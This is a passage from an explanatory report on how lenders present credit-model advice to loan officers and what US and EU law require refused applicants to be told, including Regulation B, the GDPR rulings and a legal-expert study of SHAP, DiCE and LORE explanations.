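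Deciding first is one of a group of designs called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by He and colleagues, such designs reduced over-reliance. He and colleagues also cite evidence from Chiang and Yin that a tutorial on an AI's limitations can reduce over-reliance. For language models, Marusich and colleagues cite a comparison by Bo and colleagues in which a permanent disclaimer tended to improve people's reliance. Other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

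These remedies may also be unpopular. In Pafla and colleagues' experiment, people who were less satisfied with the explanations tended to judge the answers better (a correlation of −0.25), and the researchers report a similar pattern in the 2021 experiment. This does not show that dissatisfaction improves decisions, but a lender that chose the display its officers liked best could easily reject one that made them more careful.

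Lukassen and colleagues propose warning users about unusual cases in a separate message before the narrative. The software could flag any input outside the range in the training data, such as an unusually long loan. Users would then be less likely to dismiss the problem after reading a fluent narrative. The researchers did not test this, and a range check would miss some unusual cases. In their own experiment, low electricity use would be normal in August but suspicious in January, so the software would also have to check combinations of inputs.

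Another proposal is to present arguments against the model's advice. Lukassen and colleagues mention two versions, dissenting explanations and a devil's advocate, which developers of written rationales have yet to adopt. For the refused applicant, the officer might see:

> The long loan and low balance are reasons to refuse. The reasons against refusing are that the credit history is clean and the model would approve a short loan. Is there a temporary reason for the low balance?

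The evaluative chat is the closest test of this idea among these experiments because it gave people a reason to re-examine their first decision. It did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the scripted chat, but it mostly compared people's reasons with the model's and did not present direct arguments against the advice.

Opposing arguments could also lead officers to reject good advice. Suppose the officer who made 71 correct decisions with advice alone became more sceptical of all advice, and rejected six more pieces of wrong advice but also six more pieces of right advice. She would still make 71 correct decisions, and each would take longer. The question about the balance is more promising than general scepticism because she can answer it from what she knows about the applicant.

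The lender could save time by showing opposing arguments only for scores near 0.40, where a small error in the estimate can change the decision. But the officer would then see no opposing arguments for the applicant with a score of 0.70, and might never think to ask whether she had just bought a car.

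## What the law requires decision subjects to be told

The law sets a minimum for what a lender must tell a refused applicant, but the lender can decide what to show its own loan officers. The main rules in the United States and the European Union do not mention SHAP. Whether a score, a list of attributions or a rationale satisfies these rules depends on what the applicant can learn from it.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

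In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B requires them to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either list the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days, as Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*.

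The reasons a lender gives must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender cannot simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. A letter that contained only "Your estimated risk is 0.70, and our limit is 0.40" would break the rule, even if the score was well calibrated.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues the regulation, also publishes an official commentary on it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender must give the real reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

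The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the loan case, "length of loan" and "account balance" would probably be enough. The applicant would learn which two factors mattered, but not that changing either one would have got her the loan.

If a model and a person both contribute to a decision, the reasons must come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. For example, if the lender sent all scores between 0.35 and 0.45 to a loan officer, the officer might refuse an applicant with a score of 0.38 partly because her employer was about to close. The letter would have to draw on both the model's factors and the officer's, and a SHAP chart would not show the employer's expected closure.

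The Fair Credit Reporting Act can also require a lender to disclose a credit score and the key factors that lowered it. The CFPB warns that this disclosure does not satisfy the lender's separate duty to give reasons for refusing credit.

### Turning attributions into reason codes

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scoring system, both of which resemble SHAP. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and reports the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The average covers all applicants in one method and only those who just passed in the other. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

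For a scorecard that simply adds up points, the gap is the same as the marginal SHAP value:

attribution of a factor = applicant's points − average points in the comparison group

If an applicant gets 10 points for her balance and the average is 35, the attribution is −25, whatever her other features are.

The loan and the balance interact in the lender's model, so they do not have separate points. But the lender could calculate SHAP values against each comparison group and turn the features that raised the risk into reason codes. Two kinds of applicant only just pass. One has a short loan, a low balance and a blemished history (0.40), and the other has a long loan, a healthy balance and a clean history (0.35). The last row of the table uses the 1,000 borrowers from the reliability table, assuming everyone with a score of 0.30 had a healthy balance and a blemished history.

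| Comparison group | Long loan | Low balance | Clean history | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just passed, with a risk of 0.40 | +0.40 | 0 | −0.10 | loan |
| Just passed, with a risk of 0.35 | 0 | +0.35 | 0 | balance |
| Equal numbers of both | +0.20 | +0.175 | −0.05 | loan, balance |
| All 1,000 applicants | +0.19 | +0.23 | −0.05 | balance, loan |

The two official methods can therefore rank the same reasons differently, and the lender could probably defend either order. A letter with only one reason would be harder to defend, because both the loan and the balance look like principal reasons. The model would have approved the applicant if either had been different.

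### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

The CFPB issued two circulars about credit refusals based on complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders had to give specific reasons even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on the regulation's sample forms if it was not the real one.

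The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the agency's explanation of the duty, but Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and the commentary makes no exception for complex models. The National Consumer Law Center, which writes guides for consumer lawyers, counted 67 withdrawn documents and argued that lawyers could still use them in litigation (NCLC, 2025). A court might give them less weight than before.

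The CFPB also revised Regulation B in April 2026. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists core changes on discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes, but none on the duty to give reasons.

States can require more. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. An applicant could then discover that the lender had recorded the wrong balance, which she could not learn from a refusal letter that gave only "account balance" as the reason. But a list of all the data would not show which items affected the decision.

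### Automated decisions under the GDPR

In the European Union, the main duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

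If the lender's software automatically refuses everyone with a risk above 0.40, both articles apply. If a loan officer reviews each case and often disagrees with the model, the decision may not be solely automated. But adding a person does not always take a score outside Article 22. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a probability score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. This lender calculates its own score, so the judgment does not settle how much its officers would have to contribute to take the decision outside Article 22.

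### A refused phone contract

The CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her a score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, but the firm added nothing to it.

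The explanation also appeared to be wrong, because it suggested that CK had very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

A court in Vienna had to decide what the firm should disclose. Its expert recommended giving CK her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the firm's answer. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much.

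The CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not easily understand either. The firm could not avoid its duty by arguing that its system was complicated. The explanation is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

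The judgment also suggests that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation as sufficient, one that told CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the result the firm gave her differed from the actual assessment, the firm would have to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was protected as a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the decision subject may see. National law cannot rule out access to trade secrets in advance.

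In the loan case, a score of 0.70 alone would leave the applicant in much the same position as CK, with no account of how the lender had used her data. The list of attributions would identify the data, but many applicants would not understand the base value, and anyone who subtracted the attribution for the long loan would wrongly conclude that a short loan would still be refused. The list is therefore a poor guide to how different data would have changed the result, which is the information the CJEU suggested might be enough.

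The earlier rationale, which names the loan and the balance as the main reasons, is easier to read. It does not tell the applicant what would have changed the result either, but the lender could add this by running the model twice more:

> We used the length of your loan, your account balance and your credit history to estimate your risk of default at 70%. We refuse applications when the estimate is above 40%. The estimate would have been 30% with a short loan, or 35% with the same long loan and a healthy balance. We would have approved your application in either case.

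This letter probably comes closest to what the CJEU described, but it may not be enough, because the CJEU left the Vienna court to decide CK's case and did not rule that such comparisons are always sufficient.

### Legal experts assess four explanations

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked legal experts whether existing explanation methods met the GDPR's requirements. They contacted about 30 experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts acted as legal advisers to a bank that used a random forest to assess loan applications. The explanations were for ordinary customers whose applications the bank had refused.

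All nine experts saw a global SHAP chart, which averages attributions over many applicants. Each also saw two of three explanations of a single refusal: a local SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals from the DiCE method, and a pair of rules from the LORE method. One LORE rule gave the reason for the refusal, and the other showed what would have led to approval.

| Explanation | Experts | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? |
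|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | generally no | generally no |
| Local SHAP | 8 | about evenly split | evenly split |
| DiCE | 6 | mostly no | yes, by a small majority |
| LORE | 4 | evenly split | half no, half undecided |

State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the four explanations complied with the GDPR. The global chart did worst, partly because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. The local chart showed customers where to inquire further, and one expert thought they "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". The CJEU is stricter because it treats understanding the reasons as a condition for contesting a decision effectively.

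The counterfactuals did best on helping a customer contest a decision, but the experts did not think they would help her check whether it was lawful and fair. One expert said they would make a customer happy by showing her how to improve her application, but would not help her assess the risk of discrimination. The letter with the two alternative results has the same weakness, because the applicant could learn from it that a short loan would have been approved, but not whether the lender was justified in treating long loans as risky.

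Several experts wanted plain text, usually with a chart, and some also wanted the bank to justify its decision. This supports giving applicants a rationale, but the study did not test a rationale on its own. The sample was very small and included no bank customers. The experts' answers are therefore better evidence of the objections a lender might face than of how a court would rule.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

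The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. Van den Bulck and colleagues note that under Article 86, the explanation must clearly describe the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the article could help an applicant whose case a loan officer reviewed.

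None of the three forms automatically describes the AI system's role in the decision. Neither a score of 0.70 nor the attributions show whether the software or an officer refused the applicant. The rationale could include this, but only if whoever wrote it knew what the officer had done. For example, the lender could write that the model estimated the risk, and that an officer then checked the application and found no reason to depart from the limit.

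It is less clear when applicants can start to use this right. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay may not cover it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules for those systems. Until a court or regulator settles the question, applicants cannot safely rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

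### Readable letters with false reasons

A letter can be easy to understand and still fail these duties. Suppose a language model produced this one, and the lender sent it without checking:

> We refused your application because of problems in your credit history. Paying your bills on time will improve your chances if you apply again.

The applicant's clean history had lowered her risk, so the letter gives a point in her favour as the reason for refusing her. Language models that narrate attributions sometimes make this mistake. The letter fails Regulation B because its reason is inaccurate and it omits the long loan and the low balance. The GDPR requires a description of the principles "actually applied", which the letter does not give. It would probably fail Article 86 of the AI Act too, since it gets the main elements of the decision wrong.

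Regulation B does not require the lender to explain why a long loan counts against an applicant, so adding even a short sentence such as "Long loans strain a budget" brings no legal benefit and could mislead her.

The applicant would probably notice the false claim about her credit history, because she knows that she pays her bills. She would be much less likely to question a letter that mentioned only her low balance. Her balance is low and did count against her, so she would have no reason to suspect that the lender had left out the length of the loan.
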